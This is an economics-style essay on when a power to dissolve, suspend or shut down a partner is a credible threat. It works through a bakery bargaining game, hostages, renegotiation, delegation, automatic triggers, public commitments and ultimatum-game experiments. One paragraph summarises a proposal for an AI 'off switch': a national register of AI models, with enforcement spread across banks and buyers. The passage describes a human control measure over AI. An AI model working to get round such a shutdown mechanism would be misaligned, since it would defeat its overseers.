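A court order to keep buying coal every month is different, because the seller can enforce it this month and still bargain about the next. Dissolution is like the topsoil case, since a dissolved firm has no future terms to negotiate, while suspension is like the coal contract. On this account, a party can win better terms with the power to suspend a firm than with the power to dissolve it.

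The floor result also depends on the order of moves, because it assumes that nobody can leave without first hearing another offer. According to the survey, Avner Shaked found that if a party can leave immediately after the *other* side refuses, "this is my final offer" is credible in some equilibria but not in others. Binmore and Eguia (2017) similarly argue in *Bargaining with Outside Options* that the payoffs from breaking up belong in Nash's formula if both sides make a single binding demand and talks cannot resume. They doubt that most real bargainers can prevent a counter-offer. A powerholder who can dissolve the target by signing one document is closer to Shaked's case than one who has to attend a hearing first.

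*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions and found that the floor result predicted agreements well compared with the conventional approach. But the survey notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions with a somewhat different model, and it calls for more research.

Uncertainty can shift the terms in either direction. Wickelgren notes that if the mining company did not know how much the farmer valued his soil, it might offer more than $8,000 to reduce the risk of a refusal. But in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (2009), he shows that an outside option can leave its holder worse off. In his model, a seller who can always turn to another market may limit how far a buyer with a low valuation can use delay, which can reduce the seller's payoff.

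A party with a better deal also loses more by using the power. At a 50–50 split the woman loses 30 by leaving, as in the basic game, but with a share of 60 she would lose 40. Rasmusen builds a bargaining model on this effect. Being tough raises the risk of a breakdown, and the party with the larger share has less reason to be tough because it would lose more if talks broke down. In his model this moves the division towards equal shares.

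### Damages for breach

Without the 8 in damages, leaving would be worth 28 to the woman instead of 20. How the damages affect her share depends on which bargaining model applies and who receives them.

| Damages if she dissolves the firm | Her and his payoffs after dissolution | Her share if she must choose to leave | Her share if these are the disagreement payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 and 0 | 50 | 64 |
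| 8, paid to her customers | 20 and 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 8, paid to him | 20 and 8 | 50 | 56 |

When leaving happens only by her choice, damages don't affect the split because leaving was already worth less to her than 50. When the payoffs from dissolution do affect the split, she loses 4 in ordinary years if damages go to outsiders and 8 if they go to the target, even if she never dissolves anything.

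Damages also weaken the power as a penalty. In the basic game, the damages of 8 would defeat a plain threat even if she could replace all her bread at no cost. With a threat that relies on chance, removing the damages would raise the highest risk she would accept from 10 to about 13.6 per cent. If she owes the 8 to him instead of to her customers, his loss from dissolution falls from 40 to 32, and the lowest risk that would change his decision rises from 4.8 to about 5.9 per cent.

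Courts often set damages to leave the injured party as well off as if the contract had been performed. Suppose a party who uses her shutdown power must compensate her partner for his whole loss of 40, in addition to paying her customers. Her cost of using it would rise from 30 to 70 and his loss would fall to zero, so she would not want to carry out the threat and he would have no reason to fear it. A deterrent threat against a contract partner therefore needs some limit on compensation, such as a clause that removes damages when the target has broken the rules.

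### Hostages

Liability for damages also has the advantage of making investment safer, as the economist Oliver Williamson explained in 1983. A supplier may hesitate to buy special equipment for one customer, because the customer could cancel the order and leave the equipment worthless. If the customer puts up something it would lose by cancelling, which Williamson called a hostage, the supplier takes less risk and may charge a lower price. In his model, the hostage works best when its value to the customer equals what the supplier would lose on its investment, because the customer then takes that loss into account before cancelling.

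Suppose the baker is considering an oven that costs 12 and makes only the flatbread sold in the café owner's cafés. If she could dissolve the firm the next day for free, he might refuse to buy the oven or insist on a higher price for the bread. If she would owe him 12 for dissolving the firm, he can buy the oven, but she is also less likely to dissolve the firm to punish him for taking private orders. A contract can partly avoid this conflict by making her pay if she dissolves the firm for her own convenience, but not if she does so because of a serious violation. The baker must then trust whoever decides which reason applies.

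The 40 that the baker would lose from closure is a poor hostage for his good conduct, because she can destroy it only by giving up her own bread. A good hostage matters to the person who gives it, and the holder could destroy or keep it without much loss. It should also not be too attractive to the holder. Williamson imagined a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one to a rival as a hostage. The king should send the less attractive one, because the rival will be less tempted to keep her.

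Williamson also described arrangements in which each side gives the other a hostage, such as oil companies supplying each other in different regions. Mutual dependence at the bakery can support cooperation in the same way, since an owner who wrecks the firm also loses. This dependence protects the relationship much better than it protects any single rule, because neither side wants to end a valuable partnership over a loss of 3.

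### Ending a repeated relationship

Many relationships depend on promises that no court could enforce, such as a promise to work carefully. Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson showed in 1989 how the prospect of ending an employment relationship can enforce such promises. Suppose the baker earns 1 more each month in the partnership than he could elsewhere, and there is a 95 per cent chance each month that it will last another month. The future of the partnership is then worth 19 to him on average, far more than the single gain of 2 from breaking the rule. If the chance were only 60 per cent, the future would be worth 1.5, and he would break the rule.

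In their model, cooperation depends on the total future gain, because the parties can choose wages or bonuses that divide it suitably. If he earned only 0.1 more each month, a partnership with a 95 per cent chance of continuing would be worth 1.9 to him, just too little to keep him honest. But if she gained 1 a month, she could give him some of it and still be better off. The joint gain has to cover both sides' temptations, since she may be tempted too, perhaps to delay what she owes him.

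Repeated dealings can give the powerholder a reason to end the relationship that is absent from the basic game. If each side expects the other to stop cooperating after a violation, staying is worth no more than leaving, and a plan to part can be subgame perfect. The 22 in lost services counts as a cost of dissolving the firm only if he would have kept supplying good bread. But if dissolution still costs her 8 in damages and tolerating the violation costs her 3, she prefers staying in a distrustful partnership to dissolving it.

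Jonathan Levin extended this theory in 2003 to work that only the employer can judge. An employer who saves money by giving a poor review has a reason to give one unfairly. Ending the relationship can punish the worker without rewarding the employer. In Levin's model, the best available contract may therefore end the relationship after poor performance, even though both sides lose when it ends.

A long future can also make agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation between states into two stages, bargaining over an agreement and then enforcing it. The more states value the future, the more they fear retaliation for cheating. But they also gain more from good terms that will last for years, so they may hold out longer before agreeing. Fearon adds that a state may threaten to stop cooperating just to renegotiate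 an existing deal. A powerholder might likewise threaten dissolution to get a better deal from a target that has done nothing wrong.

### Cancelling a shutdown

Any plan to punish by dissolution faces the objection that both sides would rather cancel the punishment. In the basic game, cancelling a shutdown and letting the violation continue leaves the powerholder 27 better off and the target 42 better off. If the target expects the powerholder to cancel, the threat of shutdown no longer deters it.

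Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin formalised this objection for repeated games in 1989. They required that no plan the players might have to follow be better for both of them than another such plan, because they would then agree to switch to the better one. Closing the bakery for good fails this test if the owners could return to working together. A penalty that benefits the powerholder can pass. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the offender can accept poor treatment for a while before cooperation resumes, and the other player, who gains from this, has no reason to cancel it. The baker, for instance, might supply free bread worth 5. Levin likewise showed that when both sides can see what the worker did, they can often continue on terms that are worse for the offender instead of parting.

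How renegotiation affects a shutdown threat depends on what happens if the two sides fail to settle. Suppose that they can pay each other, that a settlement ends the violation and undoes its harm, and that they split the gain from settling equally.

If the powerholder must make a final decision to shut the target down, both know she would not do it, so the shutdown power gives her nothing in the bargaining. Without a settlement, the violation continues, leaving her with −3 and the target with +2. Ending the violation is worth 1 to them jointly, so each gains 0.5. She ends up with −2.5 and the target with +2.5, so she pays the target 2.5 to stop.

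Now suppose the shutdown has begun and will finish unless both of them sign an agreement to stop it. Without a settlement she gets −30 and the target gets −40, so stopping it saves them 70 together. They split this gain equally, 35 each, by having the target pay her 5 for her signature, which leaves her with 5 and the target with −5. Because the target would lose 5 by violating, it prefers to comply, even though both know that the shutdown will never finish. Renegotiation also makes her more willing to use the threat, since she ends with 5 instead of −30.

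In general, if *C* is her cost of use and *L* is the target's loss, the target pays (*L* − *C*)/2 to stop a shutdown that has already begun. If the target would lose less than she would, she pays the target instead, so an automatic shutdown gives the target leverage. For example, a baker who has other premises ready and would lose only 10 from closure could demand 10 from her.

Her leverage can also fail to deter him if she can start a shutdown when he has committed no violation. She gains 5 by starting one, so she may do so whatever he does. If he expects to pay 5 whether or not he takes private orders, he has no reason to refuse them. The power deters him only if she can use it after a violation and cannot use it, or is much less likely to, when he complies. Legal limits on its use can therefore make it a stronger deterrent.

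A process that needs both signatures is also dangerous when the two sides misjudge each other. She might demand 20 because she thinks the closure would ruin him, while he offers 2 because he thinks her cafés would fail first. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a model by Vincent Crawford in which bargainers who back down from their demands suffer a penalty whose size they don't know beforehand. They sometimes reach an impasse, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make an impasse less likely.

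### Whether dependence restrains, gives leverage or sends a signal

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether trade prevents war. Two states that trade would both lose from a war, much as the bakery's owners would both lose from closure, and the older liberal view is that this prospect keeps the peace. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, accept that interdependent states fight less but dispute the reason. They argue that lost trade may occasionally deter minor contests but generally cannot prevent military disputes, because a loss that restrains one state may encourage another to demand more (they credit the political scientist James Morrow with a similar point). The violation in the basic game is safe for the same reason.

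In their example, states A and B compete for $100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight and would pay $20 to fight, so fighting is worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than $30. They may still fight if A knows only that B's cost is between $0 and $40, since B then has a reason to pretend that its cost is low.

Suppose A makes one final offer and thinks every cost in that range equally likely. Its best offer is $40, which B refuses a quarter of the time. If A knows that war would also cost B $10 in lost trade, A's best offer falls to $35 and the chance of war falls to one in eight. If both would lose $10 in trade, A offers $40 again and B always accepts. In this version, the prospect of losing trade makes war less likely to a greater extent than Gartzke and colleagues suggest, although it also lets A offer B less when only B depends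 on the trade.

Gartzke and colleagues think that interdependence mainly helps states reveal how determined they are. A state can show its resolve without using force by interrupting a valuable economic relationship, because a less determined state might not accept the loss. In their statistical analysis, financial and monetary ties were usually associated with peace, while the standard measures of trade had marginal or insignificant effects. This supports their view that trade alone is too narrow a measure, but it does not show that signalling caused the peace. They also cite work by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo, which found that pairs of liberal states had fewer military conflicts but more non-military ones.

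At the bakery, the woman could buy all her bread elsewhere for two weeks at an extra cost of 1. The attempt would probably cost her far more if her cafés could not manage without him. If she gets through the two weeks, he may therefore learn what he could not learn from a letter threatening dissolution: that her cost of use is nearer 2 than 30, which would make a plain threat credible. If the cafés run out of bread on the second day, he learns the opposite.

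Benson, Smith and Dong (2024), in *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War*, add changes over time. In their model, two states bargain repeatedly over a disputed policy while they trade. Either can end the trade at a one-time adjustment cost, which may rise as they come to depend on each other. A state that would lose more from a break accepts worse terms, so its dependence gives the other state leverage. But as long as dependence is stable, the states find terms that both prefer to war.

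A large *expected* increase in dependence can cause a war. A state that foresees a much weaker bargaining position may fight now, because its opponent cannot offer enough today to make up for the concessions it will demand later. Benson and colleagues stress that the conditions for this are restrictive. The increase must be large and quick, and the war must not destroy too much of what the states are fighting to protect. States can avoid the danger by limiting or ending their trade early, which may explain why such wars are rare. Benson and colleagues cite Japan's 1941 attacks in Southeast Asia as a case where fear of growing dependence on foreign raw materials led to war.

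Their result suggests that a dissolution power may be most credible early in a relationship. In her first month, the woman still has her old suppliers and could wind up the firm at a cost of perhaps 2. Five years later, after she has closed her own kitchen and designed her menu around his bread, winding it up would cost 30. If she foresees this, she may respond harshly to an early violation, or keep buying some bread elsewhere even though it costs more. The baker has the opposite incentive, so he may follow every rule until her old suppliers have found other customers.

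## Theory: ways to make the power usable

The café owner can make her threat to wind up the bakery credible by continuing to buy some of her bread elsewhere, so that she loses less if she carries it out. She can also hand the decision to a machine or another person, use a smaller penalty, or arrange to lose more if she backs down. These methods avoid the shared risk of brinkmanship.

### Lowering the cost of use

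Suppose a second bakery agrees to supply the café owner from the day the first one closes. Its bread is slightly worse and more expensive, so her loss of services falls from 22 to 2. Suppose also her contracts let her cancel orders without paying damages if she closes the bakery for safety reasons, such as the baker leaving the ovens on unattended at night to fill private orders. That removes the 8 in damages.

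The backup supplier alone lowers her cost of use from 30 to 10, and the safety clause alone lowers it to 22. Both are above the 3 she loses by tolerating the violation, so neither preparation makes her threat credible on its own. Together they lower the cost to 2, and the threat becomes credible. Bank supervisors ask for resolution plans partly for this reason, since a plan for an orderly closure makes closing a bank less costly to everyone else.

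If the second bakery charges a yearly fee to stay ready as a backup, and the arrangement prevents one violation a year, she should pay at most 3. She owes the fee even in years when nothing goes wrong, so after several quiet years she may cancel the arrangement as a waste. The backup may also fail when she needs it, for instance if both bakeries buy flour from the same mill.

How much the clause helps her depends on how likely she is to prove that it applies. If a court would wrongly reject her safety claim with probability *e*, her expected loss from use is 2 + 8*e*, which is below 3 only if *e* is below 12.5 per cent.

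*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) discusses "reducible costs," which someone incurs when making a threat and can offset later by carrying it out. Packing one's bags before threatening to move out is an example. Some preparations lower the total cost of acting, while others only shift part of it to an earlier time. At the bakery, for example, if she paid 20 in advance for bread she could collect only after a closure, closing would become cheaper, but she would have spent 20 to prevent a loss of 3.

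Quek tested how convincing such threats look in experiments with 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, and they rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. When the country would recover the cost by fighting, the average rating rose from 3.11 at a cost of 0 to 4.04 at 2 and 4.95 at 10. In the three other versions, where fighting would not recover the cost, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0. The respondents had nothing at stake, and the refund was complete, which would rarely be true with a real backup supplier.

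### Automatic triggers

She could install a device that detects private orders and winds up the firm without her approval, instead of reducing what she would lose by dissolving it. He can then no longer count on her reluctance, so he complies.

The device may also close the bakery when he has done nothing wrong. Suppose that without it he would break the rule every year, at a cost to her of 3. Each false alarm costs her 30, so if false alarms occur in more than 10 per cent of years, they cost her more on average than the violations would. If he would have broken the rule only one year in three, that limit falls to 3.3 per cent. If a backup supplier reduces the cost of each closure to 10, the limit for yearly violations rises to 30 per cent.

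False alarms also weaken deterrence, because the bakery may be closed even if the baker behaves well. With no false alarms, he complies if taking private orders would bring more than a 4.8 per cent chance of closure. If an honest bakery already faces a 5 per cent chance, private orders must raise it above 9.5 per cent before he complies.

He must also know that the device exists and that she can't switch it off. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev points out that a side can gain by removing its own option to back down, but only if its opponent sees it do so. An opponent who doesn't know may press ahead and cause the disaster that both wanted to avoid. Announcing the device is not enough, because she would benefit from claiming to have one even if she didn't. If he finds out that she has kept an override, they are back in the basic game.

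Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states have avoided such devices, and that none has tried to make its commitments more credible by letting computers start a war. He concludes that even the Soviet Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", did not let them do so. He thinks leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war more than they value the extra credibility. He limits the claim to war and expects people to bind themselves more readily where a mistake would do less harm. The café owner is closer to these leaders, since one mistaken closure would harm her as much as ten violations.

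A third party with the power to cancel false alarms could make the device safer. If an engineer caught four false alarms in five, a device that misfired in 20 per cent of years would wrongly close the bakery in only 4 per cent. But both owners would also want the engineer to cancel genuine alarms.

### Delegation

She could also give the whole decision to someone who doesn't need the bread. A trustee who loses nothing from closure and cares even a little about enforcing the agreement would wind up the firm after a violation.

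This fails if she can dismiss the trustee or change his instructions, because she would do so as soon as a violation occurred. Even if she can't, it may fail because both owners would be better off without the closure, by 69 in total, and could offer the trustee up to that amount to do nothing. She therefore needs a trustee who would lose more than that by taking the money, such as an official who would lose a career.

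Secret instructions are another difficulty, because she could announce that the trustee will be strict but privately tell him to be lenient, and the baker may suspect this. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a contract the other side cannot see does not work as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent, and that the agent and his employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Such a contract may work when those conditions do not hold.

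Delegation can weaken a threat. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The responder's veto resembles a dissolution power because using it hurts both sides. Unobserved delegation by the responder reduced her share, because proposers thought her delegate would be more willing to accept low offers.

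A delegate who loses nothing when a firm is closed also has little reason to avoid mistakes. If the trustee closed honest firms more than 10 per cent of the time, the café owner would be better off tolerating the violations, as she would with a faulty device.

In the talk *Building an Off Switch for AI* (Hadfield, 2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a national register of advanced AI models, with a law against buying or selling the services of any unregistered model. A government could shut a model out of the market by removing it from the register. Enforcement would be spread over many parties, because banks and customers would have to check the register and refuse to deal with an unregistered model, much as employers check work permits. This mainly addresses practical ability, since a developer cannot easily get round thousands of banks and buyers. The government must still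 decide to remove the model, and it may hesitate, as the café owner does, if its economy relies on that model.

### Graduated measures

A lesser penalty can be credible without any of these arrangements. Suppose she can lock the ovens at night for a month, which stops the private orders. He would lose 5, and she would lose 1 because some of the morning bread would arrive late. After a violation she would rather lose 1 than 3, so she locks the ovens. He foresees this and complies, although the penalty is only an eighth of what he would lose from dissolution.

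This works only if she can lock the ovens without his help. If he has the only key and she can get it only by threatening dissolution, the lesser measure is no more credible than dissolution. The same is true of a fine that the target can refuse to pay.

The lesser penalty may also displace the larger one. Suppose he could sell the firm's recipes to a rival for 8. Any chance of dissolution above 16.7 per cent would deter him, and until now he has put it at 20 per cent. If the lesser penalty convinces him that she would only lock the ovens, he expects to gain 8 and lose 5, so he sells the recipes. She could avoid this by giving up the lesser penalty for grave violations, but then she would have to make dissolution credible again.

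Political leaders who don't want to carry out a threat sometimes take a lesser step instead. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, note that a leader can claim that a minor action, such as boycotting an Olympic Games, fulfilled the threat. A small step may also look half-hearted. Quek interprets his results as support for Fearon's conjecture that a weak signal can reveal a lack of resolve.

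The argument for small penalties is that a powerholder can use them often. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, studied a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by letting the others contribute. Punishment could not sustain cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. Sousa concludes that people must see punishment used before they fear it. This counts against the view that a small chance of use is enough to deter, at least when people can lose only modest sums, as in a laboratory.

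Penalties can also be too small. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015) used a gift exchange game, in which one player makes a generous or mean offer and the other decides how much to give back. Adding punishment sometimes reduced cooperation, but not when the punishment was more powerful. A useful lesser measure must therefore place little burden on the powerholder and make the target lose clearly more than it gains from the violation.

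### Public commitments

She could also make it expensive to back down. Suppose she tells the other investors in town that she will wind up any firm that breaks this rule, and would lose *A* in standing if she then tolerated a violation. The threat becomes credible when

*C* < *H* + *A*.

With no other preparation, *A* must exceed 27. The other devices reduce the amount she needs to stake.

| Preparation | Cost of use | Loss from backing down needed to make the threat credible |
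|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | More than 27 |
| Safety clause only | 22 | More than 19 |
| Backup supplier only | 10 | More than 7 |
| Both | 2 | None |

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this tying hands and contrasts it with sinking costs, which means paying in advance regardless of what happens later. If she spends 5 on lawyers to show she is serious, the money is gone whether or not she dissolves the firm, and she still prefers tolerating the violation by 27. The spending can help only if he is unsure how much the rule matters to her. It is then evidence that she cares, because a partner who cared little would not have paid.

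In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, though this creates a greater risk of war. At the bakery, a stake of 28 would stop him from breaking the rule on purpose. But if he broke it because he hadn't heard her announcement, she would have to choose between losing 30 by closing the firm and losing 31 by keeping it open.

Researchers disagree about how often public threats bind the leaders who make them. Snyder and Borghard searched international crises since 1945 for leaders whose public would punish them for an empty threat, and found hardly any clear cases. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether leaders did what they had said. Historical records may understate the effect, however, because leaders who fear such punishment will avoid making empty threats.

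A working version of *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (published in 2018) estimated these costs indirectly by fitting a model to monthly records of disputes from 1993 to 2007. In the fitted model, the costs did make countries less willing to back down. But raising a country's cost of backing down also made it more likely to start disputes in 81 per cent of the pairings, so a commitment that makes a country's threats credible may also encourage it to start disputes. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how governments choose, whereas Snyder and Borghard looked for direct evidence in the historical record.

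A private powerholder may be able to commit herself more firmly with a deposit than with an announcement. She could leave 28 with a solicitor, who would give it to charity if an arbitrator finds a violation and the bakery is still open a month later. This again works only if the two owners cannot persuade the solicitor to return the money.

### The target's counter-moves

The baker may counter these preparations. Once the backup supplier and the safety clause have brought her cost of use down to 2, he needs to raise it by only a little more than 1 to make the threat empty again. He might introduce a loaf that her customers love and the second bakery can't make, or book the second bakery's spare ovens. The violation is worth 2 to him, so he would pay up to 2 for such a move. A powerholder therefore needs some margin, such as a third supplier, and has to check periodically that the backup still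 works.

He can also make closure harmful to other people. If he hires her relatives or becomes the only supplier of the local hospital, she will face complaints or lawsuits that she did not include in her first calculation. He has a reason to hide his private orders from an automatic device, and he can try to flatter or mislead a trustee. If her preparations will take a year, he may take his private orders now, while her cost of use is still 30.

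A different response to a public commitment is to make it easier for the owner to back down. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) identifies three ways a state can do this for an opponent that has publicly refused to yield: counterthreats, reassurance and normative framing. In Quek's experiments, these reduced the public penalty for backing down and the damage people thought it would do to the opponent's reputation. The baker might assure the owner's investors that the private orders were a single lapse, or argue that no decent owner puts ten people out of work over a few cakes. If this lowers the owner's stake from 28 to 20, her threat to close the firm is no longer credible.

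### Abuse and review by a court

Once the power is cheap to use, the baker has to worry that she will use it even when he has followed every rule. At a cost of 2, she would still rather keep an honest baker than dissolve the firm, so it is worthwhile for him to comply. But if closure also let her buy the ovens at a bargain price, a private benefit of 4, she would gain 2 by closing an honest firm. He would then have no reason to comply, just as when she can start a shutdown at will.

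Her net cost of use, after subtracting any private benefit, therefore has to be between zero and *H*. If it is above *H*, she won't punish a violation, and if it is below zero, she will punish even a firm that complies. In the example, where *H* is 3, preparations that lower her cost to 2 keep it within the range, but a second supplier that was better and cheaper than the first could take it below zero.

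A court can deter abuse by making the owner pay damages if she closes when there was no violation. Suppose she owes the 8 in damages whenever the court rules against her. If the court catches a wrongful closure with probability *s*, she expects to pay 8*s*, which exceeds her gain of 2 if *s* is above 25 per cent. But the court may also rule against her by mistake after a real violation. The threat of an owner with no private benefit is then credible only if the chance of such a mistake is below 12.5 per cent.

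Doubling the damages to 16 would deter abuse even if the court caught only one wrongful closure in eight. But it would also lower the error rate an honest powerholder could tolerate, to 6.25 per cent. In this example, damages can deter abuse without also deterring justified closures only if the court is more than twice as likely to condemn a wrongful closure as a justified one.

The timing of the review also matters. If she must win her case before closing the firm, a wrongful closure is less likely, but the violation continues while the court deliberates. Suppose the harm of 3 builds up evenly over a year and the case takes six months. Closure can then save her only 1.5, less than her cost of 2, so she drops the case. If the court reviews the closure afterwards, she can act at once, but if the baker wins, the judge may be able to award him only money, because his staff and customers have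 gone.

The court could instead let her suspend the bakery at once, and a judge would decide within a few weeks whether to dissolve it. A wrongly accused baker could then reopen with most of his business intact. If she cannot withdraw the case after filing it, the judge also acts as a delegate who doesn't need the bread. The suspension must still harm her less than the violation does, so she would need the second bakery's bread for those weeks.

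## Laboratory and simulation experiments

People sometimes give up money to hurt someone who has treated them unfairly, even if they will never meet that person again. If a target expects this, a threat may deter it even when the powerholder would lose more by carrying out the threat than by tolerating the violation. The theory so far treats such a threat as not credible. Economists have used games played for cash to measure how much people will give up to punish unfair treatment.

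### The veto in the ultimatum game

Fershtman and Gneezy used the ultimatum game to study delegation. In this game, a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, because rejecting it leaves both players with nothing. A proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing, and the responder's veto would have no practical effect.

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first experiment with the ultimatum game. The stakes were small because a grant of 1,000 German marks had to pay for both this experiment and another on auctions, according to *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013). Each of the 21 pairs divided a sum of 4 to 10 marks. Falk, in *Bargaining experiments*, reports that proposers offered 37 per cent on average and that seven of them offered half. When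 the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

Later experiments produced a steadier pattern. Güth and Kocher put the average offer at 40 to 50 per cent, which responders almost always accept. Hardly any accept less than 20 per cent. Given these reactions, a proposer earns most by offering 40 to 50 per cent.

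Proposers might make such offers out of kindness rather than fear of the veto. Researchers can check this by taking the veto away, which is rarely possible with real dissolution powers. Falk describes two such experiments. In one, the proposer alone decided the division, and with real money at stake the most common offer was zero. In the other, by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, the responder could still reject her own share, but the proposer kept his whatever she did. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the selfish offer that standard theory predicts. Fear of rejection therefore seems to explain much of the generosity in the ordinary game, although responders there seldom reject offers.

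### The price of punishing

A responder who rejects an offer of 2 marks out of 10 loses 2 marks and makes the proposer lose 8. The café owner in the basic game would lose more relative to the baker's loss. Winding up the bakery leaves her 27 worse off than tolerating the violation, and leaves the baker 42 worse off than getting away with it. The ratio of her loss to his is about the same as when a responder rejects an offer of 39 per cent. The preparations described in the previous section would reduce her loss relative to his.

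| Preparation | What the powerholder gives up by punishing | What the target loses | Similar to rejecting an offer of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| Safety clause only | 19 | 42 | 31% |
| Backup supplier only | 7 | 42 | 14% |

On this rough comparison, most people in her position would tolerate the violation if they had made no preparations. With a backup supplier, most would probably dissolve the firm, although in theory that threat is empty because her cost of use is still 10, which exceeds the harm of 3. The comparison leaves out that the baker broke a rule, which may anger her more than a low offer would.

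Even if most owners would not close an unprepared firm, the baker would be deterred if just one in twenty were angry enough to do it and he could not tell which kind of owner he had.

However, people don't always punish, even when it costs them little. In the best-shot game, two players contribute to a shared good in turn, but only the larger contribution counts. If the first contributes nothing, the second does best by paying for the good herself, which gives her 0.42 and him 3.70. She could reduce both payoffs to zero by also contributing nothing, much like rejecting an offer of 10 per cent in the ultimatum game. Yet Falk reports that players in two studies settled on the unequal result. He suggests that intentions explain why players respond differently in the two games. An ultimatum proposer could have offered half, whereas in the best-shot game someone has to pay for the good, so the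 first player's choice may seem less insulting. Likewise, a target that can present its violation as unavoidable may be less likely to be punished.

People also sometimes reject offers when doing so is a poor bargaining move. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth had players bargain over $30 in two rounds. A responder who rejected the first offer could make a counteroffer, but from a smaller sum. Responders rejected 16 per cent of first offers. In 81 per cent of those cases, according to Falk, they then asked for less money than they had just refused.

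### Raising the stakes

Giving up a few marks is very different from closing a business. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith raised the sum to $100 in the United States, and some responders rejected as much as $30. Lisa Cameron raised the stakes further in Indonesia, to as much as three times what the average participant spent in a month. Her paper, *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, reports that responders became more willing to accept a given percentage as the stakes rose, while proposers hardly changed their offers.

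Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in villages in north-east India with stakes ranging from 20 rupees to 20,000, about a year's income. Because proposers seldom make low offers on their own, the experimenters nudged them towards unfair ones. Rejections approached zero as the stakes rose. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a short commentary, reports that responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stake, but more than a quarter at the next level, about a month's income. A villager who rejected an offer of a fifth of that sum gave up roughly six days' income.

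One rejection in 24 is a rate of 4.2 per cent, close to the 4.8 per cent needed to deter the baker. With so few trials, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 21 per cent.

The same rate would not deter an ultimatum proposer. Suppose he is dividing 100 and considers offering 20 instead of 50. He gains 30 if the responder accepts and loses 50 if she rejects, so the lower offer leaves him better off on average unless the chance of rejection is above 37.5 per cent. Proposers in India offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. The baker has more to fear from a small chance of closure because it would harm him twenty times as much as the violation would benefit him. Ultimatum games rarely make the possible loss so much larger than the gain, so they are a poor test of the claim that a small chance of a very large loss is enough to deter.

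### Who is willing to reject

Responders' willingness to reject offers varies widely between societies. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's textbook *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent. Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* found that most of the people tested on Yasawa Island in Fiji would accept an offer of zero. In Falk's collection of results from small societies, the Tsimané of Bolivia rejected none of 70 offers, while the Hadza of Tanzania rejected 13 of 55.

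Players' beliefs about what they deserve also matter. Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders paid for theirs. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders typically received about a third. A baker who built up the firm himself might think he had earned the right to a few private orders, and his partner might partly agree.

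These differences make it hard for a target to estimate the chance of punishment from how people generally behave. A baker who had dealt only with lenient partners could badly misjudge a new one.

### Costly punishment in groups

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied people who punished strangers for exploiting a group. Each of four players received 20 money units and could contribute any number of them to a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every player, including the contributor, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. After seeing the contributions, a player could pay 1 unit to reduce another player's earnings by 3.

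Nobody met the same person twice, so punishers could not gain from their victims' later good behaviour. Even so, 84 per cent of the 240 students punished at least once in six rounds. About three-quarters of the punishments came from players who had contributed more than average and fell on those who had contributed less. Contributions rose over time when players could punish and fell when they could not.

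Each unit these punishers spent took away 3, whereas each unit the café owner spent on closing an unprepared bakery would take away only about 1.6. Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann varied this ratio in a similar experiment in 2008. Contributions rose with the damage per unit of punishment, and below a certain level of damage, punishment could not stop cooperation from declining. Sousa's finding that unlikely punishment fails to sustain cooperation is consistent with this, because the penalties in these games are modest and have to be either cheap or frequent to work.

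### Ending the relationship

Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr studied something closer to dissolution in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004). In their laboratory market, firms offered wages and requested a level of effort, but workers who accepted could work as little as they liked. In one version, firms could recognise workers from round to round and offer them new contracts, so a firm could punish a lazy worker by not rehiring him. In another, the experimenters changed the workers' identification numbers every round, which made this impossible.

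When firms could recognise workers, they kept the hard-working ones and dropped many of the others. Long partnerships formed, and average effort was about twice as high as when firms could not tell workers apart. The prospect of losing the relationship thus encouraged effort that no court enforced, as theories of repeated contracts predict.

But these firms lost very little by dismissing a worker. The market had ten workers and seven firms, and each firm could employ only one worker, so a firm could always find a replacement.

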